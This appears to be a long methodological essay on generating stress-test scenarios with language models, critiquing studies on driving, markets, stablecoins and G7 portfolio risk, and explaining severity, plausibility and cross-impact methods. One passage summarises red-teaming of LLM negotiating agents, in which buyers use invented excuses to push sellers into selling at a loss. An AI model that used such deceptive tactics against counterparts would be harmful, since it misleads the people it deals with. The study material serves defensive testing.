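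Wang and colleagues counted a scene as "long-tail" if it crossed three danger thresholds at once, including a time to collision of 1.5 seconds or less. They compared the combined system with the network alone and with a version that randomly changed features such as acceleration.

| Method | Long-tail scenes | Realism score | Interaction consistency | Sim-to-real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 17.0% | 53.9% | 75.5% | 49.8% |
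| Network with random changes | 21.6% | 50.0% | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| Network with language model | 22.8% | 52.3% | 75.4% | 51.1% |

The language model beat random changes by only 1.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report 120 simulation trials in total and no confidence intervals. Even if each method had produced 120 scenes, a 1.2-point difference would be one or two scenes, and its standard error would be about 5 points. By the same calculation, the 5.8-point gain over the network alone would be only slightly larger than its standard error.

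The results in the other columns favor the language model somewhat more. Random changes lowered all three quality scores, while the language model kept them close to those of the network alone. But the researchers defined these composite scores themselves, and the differences are again a few points. I think the language model may have made scenes dangerous with less damage to their realism, but the study gives almost no evidence that it found more dangerous scenes than random changes did.

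In *LLM-empowered Agents Simulation Framework for Scenario Generation in Service Ecosystem Governance*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2025) simulated a market for APIs, which are interfaces that let one program use another's services. One language-model agent generates changes in demand, including extreme ones; a second models the relationships between services; and a third plans and adjusts the experiment. To keep the extreme scenarios realistic, a program first discards those whose credibility scores are too low, then selects the high-risk ones from the rest. If the program added the credibility and risk scores together instead, a large enough risk could make up for poor credibility, and the program could select an implausible scenario such as a world war.

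In Zhou and colleagues' main result, the generated scenarios deviated from the original market data by 0.0783, compared with 0.2685 for the next best method. This measures closeness to past data, and a perfect copy would get the best possible score, zero, so the result does not show whether the extreme scenarios are good. They present the coverage of extreme conditions in a chart but do not give a number for it.

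### Simulated attackers and unrelated ideas

Some plans have opponents who would look for weaknesses. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar, and people who expect it to fail may try to profit by making it fail. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (You, Kuehlkamp and Joshi, 2026) tests a program that decides which assets to hold in reserve. The simulated market has twelve agents, including two attackers that can spread rumours, coordinate with each other and time their withdrawals to do the most damage.

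A conventional alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random shocks from a fixed distribution. You et al. argue that attackers run by language models could discover strategies that nobody had specified, react to the content of news and leave a record of their reasoning. These advantages are plausible, but the researchers didn't measure them. Language-model agents took 45 to 90 seconds for each round of reserve decisions, compared with milliseconds for Monte Carlo shocks, so for the 1,200 main runs the researchers used simpler programs that imitated the agents' behaviour.

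In a simulated crash, the price strayed at most 3.2 percent from its target under the new reserve program, compared with 7.4 percent under an existing design. This test ran the program against the simpler agents, so it does not show that language-model attackers find weaknesses that random shocks miss. You et al. left the comparison with real crisis data for later work.

Their cost estimate also looks too low. They put the cost of running the language model for a 1,200-run experiment at $2 to $5, based on a price of $0.27 per million tokens. Twelve agents making one decision at each of 100 steps would need 1.44 million model calls over 1,200 runs. Five dollars would pay for about 13 tokens per call, fewer than the prompt alone contains.

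Another way to find unexpected attacks is to give the model material unrelated to the problem. Huang, Payne and colleagues did this for price negotiations between two AI agents in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a Microsoft Research article. When they simply asked language models for negotiating tactics, they got familiar ones, such as opening with an extreme offer. They then supplied 2,500 Wikipedia articles, one at a time, and generated about twelve tactics from each, about 30,000 in total.

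In one scenario, generated from an article on neural networks, a buyer claimed that a mathematical fault in its payment software prevented it from offering more than 3 dollars per coffee bean. The seller valued each bean at 4 dollars, so it would lose money by accepting. Sellers run by GPT-5 made a loss in 0.5 percent of negotiations, those run by Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2 percent, and those run by Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1 percent.

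GPT-5 had no losses in 1,000 negotiations against a buyer who didn't use these tactics. The formula for a record with no events gives an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on its ordinary loss rate, so the tactics probably made a difference, though a small one. Huang and colleagues report no such baseline for the other two models, and Qwen3-4B might accept bad offers even from an ordinary buyer. They also don't report how often the familiar tactics led to losses, so it's hard to tell how much the Wikipedia articles contributed.

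The manufacturer could use the same idea without the bargaining. Given an article about beetles, the model might write a scenario in which border inspectors find insects in the supplier's wooden pallets and hold every shipment. Most seeds would produce nothing useful, so the managers would need a quick way to score the results before anyone read them.

### Testing the language model itself

The roles can also be reversed, so that a language model makes the decisions and a conventional program searches for conditions that make the model fail. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applied adaptive stress testing to language models performing tasks such as steering a simulated car.

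The search program froze the traffic at one moment and varied the information the model received about it. It could hide up to three of four kinds of information (position, speed, acceleration and lane). It could also add noise, shuffle the order of the details, remove worked examples and choose between a cautious and an aggressive driving style. That makes (2⁴ − 1) × 2⁴ = 240 combinations. For each combination it tried, the program collected five decisions from the model. It received a reward whenever a change made those decisions less consistent or, in another version, more dangerous.

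Testing all 240 combinations for 20 traffic situations, with five decisions each, takes 24,000 model responses and can cost more than 100 dollars, so Chakraborty and colleagues tried searches that covered only 60 combinations. In searches for inconsistent answers, the model gave more than two different answers in 43 to 47 percent of the combinations tested, whether the search covered all 240 or only 60. The partial search therefore gave a fair picture of how unstable the model's answers were. But a random sample of 60 would be expected to give about the same percentage, so the comparison doesn't show that the search was good at finding the worst conditions.

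The basic reward treats the loss of any sensor as equally acceptable. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest penalising the loss of sensors that rarely fail, which would push the search towards more likely failures.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

The main objection to all these searches is that they exploit faults in the simulator. Suppose the manufacturer's spreadsheet adds up all closures without checking whether they overlap. A port strike and a customs strike in the same ten weeks would count as 20 weeks of disruption. With 12 weeks of stock, the spreadsheet would show a loss of 17.2 million, although the true figure is 1.2 million. A language model given only the scores would soon learn to write scenarios with many simultaneous strikes.

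Errors that favour no particular scenario also inflate the highest score. The simulator's score is the true loss plus an error, L(a, s) + e(s), so a search for the highest score tends to select scenarios with large positive errors. If 100 scenarios each had a true cost of 8.6 million, and the simulator's errors were normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 million, the highest score would average about 16.1 million. With 1,000 such scenarios it would average about 18.3 million, so the longer search would seem to have found a worse scenario even though they all cost the same.

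The most direct check is to rescore the worst scenarios in a second simulator that other people built independently. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the average score in this example falls back to 8.6 million. But if both simulators assume, for example, that every part in stock is usable, they can still be wrong in the same way.

Comparing a decision with another one can also expose a fault. *Adaptive Stress Testing* includes a differential version, which looks for cases where the tested system fails and a baseline system does not. This removes scenarios that no system could survive and simulator faults that make both systems fail. In Wang and colleagues' driving simulations, cars collided in 97.1 percent of the most dangerous scenes, but also in 96.2 percent of the "relatively safe" ones. Running a second driving system through the same scenes would help show whether the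 first system or the test was at fault.

Ordinary software should enforce the limits on a scenario, because a language model may exceed them. Hodge and colleagues told their model to use no more than 10 obstacles, but some layouts had more, so they recommend an automatic check. They acknowledge that their simulated room differs from the places where a real robot would work.

The seller tested in the negotiation study was a real language model making real mistakes, but in an artificial market. A shop could add a line of code that rejects any price below cost, and then none of the 30,000 tactics would make it sell at a loss.

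The manufacturer's best check on the defect scenario may be to call the supplier, because the model made up the 13 weeks of undetected defects. If the supplier's tests would catch such a fault within three weeks, all the defective parts would still be at sea and the whole stock would be usable. The factory would then stop for one week instead of 11, and the loss would fall from 23.2 million to 3.2 million.

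## How severe a generated scenario is, and what sets its severity

A scenario's severity is how far its conditions depart from the baseline, in stated units. The export-licence scenario leaves the manufacturer without deliveries for 15 weeks. If the managers expect one week of disruption in an ordinary year, the scenario's severity is 14 weeks. The same 15 weeks would be less severe for a company that already expects its only sea route to stay shut for two months, because its baseline is longer.

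### Levels, changes and losses

How severe a scenario looks depends on which of its numbers people compare. In June the Federal Reserve (2026) compared this year's bank stress test scenario with last year's. Unemployment peaks at 10 percent in both, but the recession in the 2026 scenario is milder by other measures. Unemployment starts higher and rises by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points in the 2025 scenario. Output falls by 4.6 percent from peak to trough, compared with 7.8 percent in the 2025 scenario.

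Confusing a change with a level misstates a scenario's severity. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that unemployment in its stress-test scenario "rises nearly 5.5 percentage points, to a peak of 10 percent". *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (regreport.info, 2026) described the rate as "rising to nearly 5.5%, to a peak of 10%". Unemployment was already 4.5 percent, so a reader who stopped at the first figure would expect a rise of about one point instead of nearly five and a half.

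The opposite mistake makes a scenario look too severe rather than too mild. Suppose the generator writes that a shipment takes 15 weeks to arrive, and the voyage normally takes 5. Deliveries are then 10 weeks late, which 12 weeks of stock would cover, so the loss is 1.2 million dollars. If the spreadsheet treats the 15 as weeks of disruption, the factory appears to stop for 3 weeks and the loss rises to 7.2 million dollars.

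*A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025) scores the scenarios in EU-wide bank stress tests by their largest departure from the baseline and by the most extreme values they reach. On the second measure, the average of mild past episodes scores 0 and the worst past episode scores 100. If the manufacturer's mild disruptions averaged 2 weeks and its worst lasted 7, a 6-week scenario would score 80. If the worst had lasted 12 weeks, the same scenario would score 40. A short record probably contains no long disruption, so it makes moderate scenarios look extreme.

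More elaborate measures of severity can rank the same scenarios in different orders. When Figueres and colleagues estimated how far the economy's usual shocks would have to shift to produce each scenario, the 2023 scenario came out slightly more severe than the 2025 one. The 2025 scenario came out more severe when they took financial stress into account.

They also keep severity separate from banks' losses, because higher interest rates can hurt the economy while raising what banks earn on their loans. Similarly, a 10-week disruption is equally severe however much stock the manufacturer has, but it costs far more with 2 weeks of stock than with 12.

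### Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall

Financial studies usually summarise losses with two numbers. Value-at-Risk (VaR) at the 95 percent level is the loss that only the worst 5 percent of outcomes exceed. Expected Shortfall, also called Conditional Value-at-Risk or CVaR, is the average loss in that worst 5 percent.

Suppose the managers simulate 100 equally likely years with 12 weeks of stock. In 95 of them the stock is enough and the loss is 1.2 million dollars. The other five have disruptions of 13, 14, 16, 20 and 30 weeks, with losses of 3.2, 5.2, 9.2, 17.2 and 37.2 million. VaR is 1.2 million, because only five years are worse than that, and CVaR is the average of those five, 14.4 million. If the longest disruption lasted 52 weeks instead of 30, CVaR would rise to 23.2 million, but VaR would stay the same because it doesn't measure how bad the worst years are.

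### The G7 experiment

Soleimani's study of the G7 economies used both measures to examine what sets a scenario's severity. It first appeared in December 2025, and a revision in October 2026 used a newer model and had more cautious conclusions.

In the revised version, a language model wrote scenarios for the last quarter of 2027. Each scenario included figures for economic growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate, along with an explanation and a list of the industries most at risk. The baseline came from the International Monetary Fund's April 2026 projections.

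Each of the 30 prompts included a severity band, which set how far growth should fall short of the baseline. Eight prompts were for a "contained" shock, such as a supply problem, 17 were for a "severe" one, and five were for a "systemic" one, such as a worldwide shortage of credit. Soleimani ran every prompt for all seven countries in four settings: with a retrieved profile of the country's economy, with news headlines, with both, and with neither. Each run therefore produced 840 scenarios. Soleimani did three runs with GPT-5.6-luna, two using the same setup with severity bands and one without the bands, and one run with Llama-3.1-8B, with the bands.

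A program then turned each scenario into a portfolio loss:

1. It subtracted the baseline from the model's figures to get the departures in growth, inflation and interest rates.
2. A plausibility gate, meaning a set of automatic rules, rejected scenarios that were malformed or contradicted themselves, or in which growth fell less than half a point short of the baseline.
3. The program converted the departures into changes in the prices of shares, bonds and gold. The central setting assumed that each point of lost growth takes 3.5 percent off share prices.
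4. It simulated many possible paths for the portfolio over 63 trading days, using price swings somewhere between those of calm and crisis periods.
5. It calculated VaR and CVaR from these paths and divided them by their historical values. A VaR multiple of 4 means that VaR was four times as large as in the past.

Soleimani did this for two portfolios. The first held US shares, government bonds and gold, and the second was spread across the sectors of the US stock market. The multiples in the table are averages over both portfolios, and the last two columns refer to the first.

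| Run | Accepted scenarios, out of 840 | VaR multiple | CVaR multiple | Partial η² for prompt | Partial η² for country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 838 | 4.06 | 2.44 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, repeated | 838 | 4.06 | 2.44 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, no severity bands | 840 | 3.36 | 2.06 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 744 | 4.28 | 2.56 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

### How much the prompt determined

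Partial eta squared, written η², measures how much of the variation in the results goes with one factor, such as the choice of prompt:

partial η² = V / (V + E).

V is the variation the factor accounts for, and E is the variation none of the factors explains. A value of 0.87 means the choice of prompt accounted for six to seven times as much variation as was left unexplained. Because each factor has its own denominator, the values can add up to more than 1, as 0.87 and 0.14 do.

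The measure can mislead when used to compare models. If the prompts account for 100 units of variation in each of two models, but 15 units are unexplained in one and 150 in the other, the values are 0.87 and 0.40, even though the prompts had the same effect. Llama's scenarios varied four to seven times as much as GPT's within the same level of severity, which lowers Llama's value. The prompts still had a larger absolute effect on GPT's scenarios, where growth differed by an average of 4.35 points between the mildest and harshest levels, compared with 2.59 for Llama.

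Soleimani warns that the 0.87 is largely built into the design, because the prompts specified how severe each scenario should be. At each level of severity, GPT's average growth shortfall was within 0.2 points of the middle of the band. In the more informative run, which had no bands, the average shortfall dropped from 3.85 to 2.20 points, and its standard deviation from 1.48 to 0.63. So GPT wrote much the same shallow recession whether the theme was a labour shortage or a global credit crisis. It also labelled 95 percent of these scenarios "severe" and none "contained", so the label no longer distinguished them.

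The prompt also influenced figures for which it gave no range. It accounted for most of the variation in GPT's inflation figures (a partial η² of 0.92), although no prompt said how much inflation should change. Some of this influence is probably sound economics, since a jump in energy prices should raise inflation and a collapse in commodity prices should lower it.

In GPT's main run, the ten scenarios with the highest CVaR multiples for the first portfolio all came from a single prompt, about a crisis spreading from emerging markets. Their growth shortfalls ranged from 5.7 to 7.3 points and their CVaR multiples from 3.34 to 3.61. Soleimani points out that without this prompt, the whole upper end of the results would have disappeared. The worst of the 838 scenarios therefore depends mostly on which prompts were used, and is not a reliable guide to the worst the model could generate.

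### Differences between countries

Canada appeared to face the worst scenarios and Japan the mildest, in both GPT's main run and Llama's. Most of this difference came from their baselines. If a model gives two countries the same growth figure of −2 percent, but their baselines are 1.9 and 0.5 percent, they fall short of baseline by 3.9 and 2.5 points. The first country's shock therefore looks much worse.

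The levels Llama generated usually contradicted the changes it stated. When Soleimani used the stated changes instead, the partial η² for country fell from 0.09 to 0.01, and the VaR multiple fell from 4.28 to 3.99, slightly below GPT's. Llama's extra severity and its differences between countries therefore came mostly from errors in the baseline, and had little to do with forecasting a worse downturn in general or for Canada.

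### Alarming stories with mild numbers

A bank's risk committee is likely to read a scenario's story, while the bank's capital plan uses its numbers. To check whether the two agree, Soleimani had a text classifier rate how severe each story sounded and compared the ratings with the growth shortfalls. The ratings had no detectable link to the shortfalls in GPT's severe and systemic scenarios, which made up almost three quarters of the total. Llama's scenarios showed no link at any level of severity.

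GPT's contained scenarios were an exception. Deeper recessions came with more alarming stories, and the correlation with the change in growth was −0.85. But that figure includes a large correction by Soleimani for a 5.8-fold narrowing in the range of growth shortfalls, because a narrow range makes correlations look weaker. With the standard formula, that adjustment turns a correlation of −0.27 into −0.85. The narrow bands do not seem to explain the lack of correlation elsewhere, since the correlation in the run without bands was 0.014.

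The classifier is a weak point because nobody has compared its ratings with those of economists, and it never rated a story as normal. A noisy measure makes a real link harder to see, so the true link between the stories and the numbers may be stronger than the results suggest. Even so, approving the story is not a substitute for checking the numbers, because a 10-week war and blockade would be no harder on the manufacturer's factory than a 10-week paperwork delay. The manufacturer's managers could do a better version of this test by rating how bad each disruption sounds before they see how many weeks it lasts.

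### The gate and the repeated run

The plausibility gate rejected 2 of GPT's 840 scenarios in the main run, or 0.2 percent, and none in the run without bands. This could be because the scenarios were excellent or because the gate was undemanding. Soleimani treats the gate as a guard against malformed or contradictory output, and passing it does not mean that an economist would find the scenario plausible. The same system gave each scenario a plausibility score, which averaged 4.66 with the bands and 4.03 without them. It's odd that the recessions generated without bands scored lower, since they were milder and should be easier to believe.

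When GPT was run twice with the same setup, only 54 percent of the growth shocks and 57 percent of the titles matched, but the average VaR multiples were almost the same, at 4.058 and 4.064. The ten industries named most often were also the same in both runs. In the main run, the top three were banks, commercial property and construction.

The match between the averages is unsurprising, because both runs used the same severity bands and GPT stayed close to the middle of each one. Two runs are also too few to show how much the averages usually vary. The result does suggest that the managers should save any scenario they want to discuss next month, because running the prompt again will probably give them a different one.

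### Larger losses without a fatter tail

The scenarios multiplied VaR by about four but CVaR by only about two and a half. The first portfolio's CVaR was 1.86 times its VaR historically, but only about 1.15 times its VaR in the scenarios.

For example, suppose VaR is 5 percent and CVaR is 9.3 percent, which gives the historical ratio of 1.86. If every outcome gets worse by 10 percentage points, VaR rises to 15 percent and CVaR to 19.3 percent. VaR has tripled while CVaR has only roughly doubled, so the ratio falls to 1.29. All the outcomes are worse, but the worst ones are no further from the rest than before.

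In a real crisis, the worst outcomes can become much worse. Investors who have to sell push prices down, which forces others to sell, and buyers may disappear. A bank that used these results would allow for a bad quarter but could badly underestimate its losses in a disastrous one. This underestimate would come mainly from the loss calculation, which lowers the portfolio's average return, so a better language model would not fix it.

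The multiples also depend on how far share prices are assumed to fall for each point of lost growth, which Soleimani set by hand. With the same GPT scenarios, assuming a 2 percent fall gives a VaR multiple of 3.48, and assuming 5 percent gives 4.61. This difference is larger than the effect of removing the severity bands. Soleimani tried to estimate the relationship from 43 quarters of US data, but the estimate had the wrong sign, which would mean that share prices rise when growth disappoints. The results are therefore useful for comparing prompts and models under one set of assumptions, but they don't measure how much money an investor would lose.

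The loss calculation also limits what the experiment can show about retrieval. The country profiles had no detectable effect on losses in any run. But they all followed the same template, and a scenario's text could affect the main loss calculation only through a term that contributed less than 0.4 percent of the change in returns. Even a profile that greatly improved the story would have left losses almost unchanged, unless it also changed the figures for growth, inflation or interest rates.

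### The first version's claims

The first version concluded that language models can write "severe, coherent, and broadly stable" scenarios when given suitable background information and checks. The revision concludes, more cautiously, that models are not ready to set the size of a shock by themselves.

| | First version, December 2025 | Revision, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.6-luna |
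| Accepted scenarios in the main run, out of 840 | 627 | 838 |
| Partial η² for prompt, both portfolios together | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Average VaR multiple for the OpenAI model | 1.46 to 1.48 | 4.06 |
| Themes among the ten worst scenarios | Five | One |
| Claim about repeatability | One run described as deterministic | Averages repeat, but individual scenarios do not |

These differences don't show that the newer model writes harsher scenarios, because Soleimani also changed the prompts and the loss calculation. In the revision, Soleimani also withdraws the claim about determinism. Models in the GPT-5 family accept only a temperature of 1, so no user setting makes their output repeat exactly.

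The first version may also have reported levels as changes. Its average interest-rate "shocks" of 5.0 points for the United Kingdom and 1.3 points for Japan look more like interest rates than changes in them. For Canada, it gives average shocks of −1.4 points for growth and 3.3 points for inflation. If these are levels, they can be compared with the revision's Canadian baseline of about 1.9 percent for growth and 2.1 percent for inflation, although that baseline is for a date one year later. Inflation would then be only about 1.2 points above the baseline, and growth about 3.3 points below it. The first version would therefore have shown the inflation shock at almost three times its actual size and the growth shock at less than half.

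### Small models and no outside check

Both models in the revised experiment are small by current standards, and Soleimani ran GPT-5.6-luna without its step-by-step reasoning. There seems to be no published test of stronger models on the same prompts. A stronger model would probably follow a severity band just as closely, since GPT-5.6-luna does so almost perfectly. Without a band, a stronger model might do better, because it could look up past recessions and work out how deep a credit crisis tends to be compared with a labour shortage, instead of giving both about the same depth. Testing this would cost little and would show whether the shallow recessions are a weakness of small models or a more general problem.

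No economist rated the scenarios, and Soleimani did not compare them with what later happened, so nobody knows whether an average shortfall of 3.85 points or one of 2.20 points makes the better stress test. The official bank scenarios are not a direct benchmark, because the Federal Reserve's 4.6 percent is a fall in output from peak to trough, while Soleimani's figures are shortfalls in growth against a forecast.

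### Regulators prescribe severity too

A defender of generated scenarios could reply that bank supervisors always choose the severity of a test, and banks then work out the consequences. On this view, a model that produces the requested severity is working as intended. Soleimani similarly recommends that a regulator or risk committee set the size of the shock, and that the model then describe how the shock spreads, which industries it hits and how inflation and interest rates respond.

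This is a good reply on the division of work, but it makes the choice of severity more important, and supervisors have to defend their choice in public. The Federal Reserve's published guides give a range for each of several variables. For 2026 it set some of them, such as peak stock market volatility, in or near the top third of their ranges. It explained that share prices had risen by about 41 percent in two years, and that it generally makes its scenarios harsher when the economy is growing or asset prices have risen, so that the tests don't amplify booms and busts. It invited public comments on a draft, and the final version reduced the shocks to some commodities and mortgage-backed securities.

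Such a process does not settle how severe a test should be. According to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, Governor Michael Barr warned that recent changes to the Fed's models had made the test less severe and damaged its credibility, and argued that putting the models out for comment would make them stagnate. In September the Fed's board nevertheless voted 6–1 to seek comments on its scenarios and models every year, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Critics can dispute a published figure and the reasons for it, but a severity band in a prompt may have no reasons behind it, and readers of the finished scenario may not know that the prompt contained one.

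### The band that chose the stock

The manufacturer's prompt has this problem because the range of disruption lengths it asks for determines which stock level the scenarios favour. The managers asked for 10 to 16 weeks without deliveries, and the largest stock is the cheapest choice in every scenario that follows the prompt. If they had asked for 3 to 6 weeks, every scenario would have favoured 6 weeks of stock.

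Leaving the band out would not solve this. If the model tended to write disruptions of about 5 weeks, 6 weeks of stock would look best, and the severity would come from the model instead of the managers' own choice. The managers would also find this harder to notice, because the prompt would not state a length for the disruption.

It is better to choose several bands of disruption length and write down a reason for each. One could run from 3 to 6 weeks, and another from 7 to 12 weeks, which only the largest stock fully covers. The longest could start at 22 weeks, which would ruin the company even with 12 weeks of stock. The managers can then ask what could cause a disruption of each length and how the company could shorten it. They still need other evidence to judge how likely each length is.

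## How to judge whether a scenario is plausible

People use the word "plausible" for at least four properties, and a scenario can have one of them and lack another. When two managers call the export-licence scenario plausible, one may mean that nothing rules it out, while the other means that it is likely enough to justify a bigger warehouse.

| Meaning | Question to ask | The export-licence scenario |
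|---|---|---|
| Possible | Does it break a law of nature, a known fact or the plan's own arithmetic? | No. Governments do license exports, and the dates allow for a 5-week voyage |
| Internally consistent | Given the rest of the story, would each part turn out this way? | It depends on what other buyers do |
| Probable enough to matter | Is this kind of event likely enough to change the decision? | Unknown. The choice between 6 and 12 weeks of stock turns on about 5 percent a year |
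| Convincing | Do readers believe it? | Probably, since every event has a stated cause |

Scenario planners usually call a scenario plausible if it is possible and consistent. *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection* (Mokinski, 2017), a poster from Germany's central bank, uses the word for a scenario with a non-negligible probability. A committee that asks for "severe but plausible" scenarios should specify which meaning it wants, because a language model can answer a vague request with a story that is convincing but fits neither.

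### Whether anything rules it out

Anyone who calls a scenario impossible should have to name the constraint it would violate. "It has never happened" doesn't count as a reason, since energy planners used it to leave a closure of the Strait of Hormuz out of their 2022 exercise.

Software can catch errors in dates and quantities, such as a shipment that leaves in week 15 on a 5-week voyage and arrives in week 16. But these checks are easy to pass, and the automatic gate in the G7 experiment let through nearly everything the newer model wrote.

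Claims about the outside world take more work to check. Suppose a scenario keeps a port shut for 22 weeks. One well-documented case of a similar port staying shut that long would show that it can happen, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence that it can't, just as twenty calm years did not rule out a long disruption.

### How detail makes a story convincing

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations, and their average answer was 0.47 percent.

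The second answer should have been the lower one. If A is the invasion and B is the suspension, then

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B) ≤ P(B),

because every year with both events is also a year with a suspension. Rating a combination as more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

The forecasters' mistake is partly excusable because each person saw only one version. Those who read only about the suspension may not have thought of an invasion as a cause. If so, their estimate was too low, and the longer version usefully reminded the others of a danger. But people also make the mistake when they see both versions. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people about the tennis champion Björn Borg, 72 percent rated "lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "lose the first set".

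A motive can have the same effect. In another test, people judged it more likely that a businessman had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all. The motive rules out every other reason for the killing, so it can only lower the probability. Asking the model to explain why each event leads to the next can lead readers to make the same error, because the explanations make the whole story easier to believe. They also let a reader find the weak step.

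In an earlier example, an export-licence rule had a 1 percent chance of ruining the manufacturer. If a tariff dispute causes 80 percent of such cases, a scenario that includes the dispute has a 0.8 percent chance. With enough details, any scenario becomes extremely unlikely, even one that describes exactly what later happens. The managers should therefore estimate the chance of the kind of event, such as any export rule that stops deliveries for 12 weeks or more, rather than the chance of a particular story.

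Rewording the question can also reduce errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. Asking first how many men were over 55 cut this to 31 percent. Asking "how many of the 100 participants" rather than what percentage cut it to 25 percent, and doing both cut it to 11 percent. According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that asking about frequencies makes such biases disappear. In this case, it removed most of the error but not all.

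The managers can test how much reading a detailed scenario raises their estimate of its likelihood. Half of them read only the outcome, "an export rule stops our deliveries for 12 weeks or more", and the other half read the full scenario. Each person then estimates how many of 100 similar companies would suffer that outcome in the next year. If those who read the full scenario give higher numbers, the managers should find out whether those readers learned of a real cause they had overlooked or just had something vivid to picture.

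### Cross-impact balance, worked by hand

Cross-impact balance is a method for checking whether the parts of a scenario fit together. As described in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009), experts list the main factors and a few possible states for each, then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3. In earlier cross-impact methods, experts had to estimate conditional and joint probabilities, which required much more mental calculation, according to *Using cause-effect graphs to elicit expert knowledge for cross-impact balance analysis*.

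The manufacturer can use this method to judge whether the other maker would have parts to spare in the export-licence scenario. If it did, and the manufacturer's engineers had approved its part in advance, the scenario would leave a gap of only one week. The managers choose three factors with two states each and agree on these invented scores. Each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

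| | Exports free | Exports licensed | Normal orders | Hoarding | Spare parts | No spare parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exports free** | – | – | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| **Exports licensed** | – | – | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| **Normal orders** | +1 | −1 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| **Hoarding** | −1 | +1 | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| **Spare parts** | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| **No spare parts** | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | – | – |

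To test a scenario, the managers add up the rows for its three states. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total, with ties allowed. In symbols, if zⱼ is the state of factor j and C(zᵢ, l) is the score that the state of factor i gives to state l, then

Σᵢ C(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ C(zᵢ, l), for every factor j and each of its states l.

Suppose the generator writes that exports need a licence, other buyers hoard, and the other maker still has parts to spare. The totals are:

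- **Exports:** free −1, licensed +1. The scenario has licensed exports, which fits.
- **Other buyers:** normal orders −2 + 1 = −1, hoarding 2 − 1 = +1. The scenario has hoarding, which fits.
- **The other maker:** spare parts −1 − 2 = −3, no spare parts 1 + 2 = +3. The scenario has spare parts, which does not fit.

The rescue fails because the licences that cut off the manufacturer also send every other customer to the same maker. Only two of the eight possible combinations are consistent. In one, exports are free, orders are normal and parts are available. In the other, exports are licensed, buyers hoard and no parts are left. Weimer-Jehle's own example, in which five people influence one another's opinions, has 243 combinations, of which only two are consistent.

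If the other maker has nothing to sell and the supplier gets its licence only in week 26, the manufacturer goes 26 weeks without deliveries. Even with 12 weeks of stock, it loses 29.2 million dollars, so approving the part in advance is not enough. The managers could also pay the other maker to reserve some of its output for them, so that neither licences nor hoarding would affect their supply. All the scores in the last two columns would then be zero, the two states would tie, and the rescue would become consistent.

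The result depends on the scores, which are judgements. Abdelwahed and colleagues mention a simpler method, morphological analysis, which checks whether each pair of factors is compatible. It needs less from the experts, but it cannot weigh one influence against another.

### A panel played by one model

Scoring gets laborious as the number of factors grows. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a study of Germany's energy transition, used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to do the scoring by playing five experts in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the wider European setting. The simulated experts argued over each item and then recorded an agreed answer. They settled on 15 factors with three states each, which gives over 14 million possible combinations and requires 1,890 influence scores.

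They also rated their confidence in each score from 1 to 5. A program drew new scores at random around the agreed ones, with a wider spread where confidence was low, and added further shocks. It did this 10,000 times, simulating Germany from 2025 to 2050 in each run. A simulated panel of stakeholders then chose one path, in which Germany's emissions move towards net zero and hydrogen plays a limited role.

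In that path, climate policy tightens in 2045 and public acceptance falls by 2050. The program drew these changes at random and independently of each other, but a reader would probably conclude that the tougher policy caused a backlash. According to the study, this kind of consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a coherent story, and the causal language in its narrative is only interpretation.

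The full transcript of the simulated discussions is more than 250,000 words long, so a specialist could in principle trace any score back to an argument. But no human experts supplied or corrected the scores, so the 10,000 runs will mostly vary the size of any mistake the model made.

### Statistical distance from the past

When scenarios consist of numbers, analysts can measure how unusual each one is with the Mahalanobis distance, d:

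d² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m).

Here x is the list of values in the scenario, m is the list of their averages, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each value varies and how the values move together. The distance is measured in standard deviations (the usual size of a departure from the average) and adjusted for correlation.

Take two numbers that the manufacturer could track each month, the waiting time for its part and the price of freight. Suppose their correlation is 0.6, because long waits and expensive freight usually come together. If a scenario puts them a and b standard deviations from their averages, the formula becomes

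d² = (a² − 2 × 0.6ab + b²) / (1 − 0.6²).

If waiting times and freight prices both rise by three standard deviations, d² = (9 − 10.8 + 9) / 0.64 = 11.25, so d is about 3.4. If waiting times rise by three and freight prices fall by three, d² = (9 + 10.8 + 9) / 0.64 = 45, so d is about 6.7. The individual shocks are the same size, but the second distance is larger because waiting times and freight prices usually move together.

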